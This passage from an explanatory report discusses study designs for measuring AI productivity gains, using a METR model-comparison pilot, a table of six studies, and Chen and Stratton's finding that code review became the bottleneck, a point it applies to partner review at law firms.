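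It may also be too late to find lawyers who work without AI, as the Pakistani trial showed with judges. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing two AI models. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and all had to speed up the same model-training program. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, and because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold the tasks that AI does best. The design measures only the newer model's gain over the older one, not the total gain from AI. It would also be harder to apply to legal memos, which are not as easy to score as a program's running time.

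Several existing studies have parts of the ideal design.

| Study | Participants | Random assignment | Time | Finished work counted | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Law students and recent graduates | Yes | Timed by participants | No | Blind grading |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Law students | Yes | Timed by participants | No | Blind grading |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | Yes | Recorded by website | No | Accuracy |
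| Mehmood and colleagues | Pakistani judges | Yes, by judge | Not recorded | Cases resolved, by district | Opinions compared by GPT and two lawyers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers | No | Payroll hours | No | Workers' own reports |
| Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* | Software firms | No, firms adopted at different times | Logs of work events | Software output | Revisions and review comments |

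None of the six studies combines randomly assigned access to AI, recorded time and a count of matters for practising lawyers. The Pakistani study comes closest in law, and would have come closer if it had counted cases by judge instead of by district.

Chen and Stratton studied records of 300 million work events, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in activity at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet done so. Both coding assistants and agents increased the amount of coding, but software output rose by less. With agents, reviewers took longer, requested revisions to a larger share of code changes and left more comments, so review became the bottleneck.

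At law firms, the partner who reads every draft before it goes to the client is a bottleneck. If associates draft twice as fast but partners take longer to review each draft, a study of associates' drafting time will show a large gain, while a count of closed matters might show hardly any.
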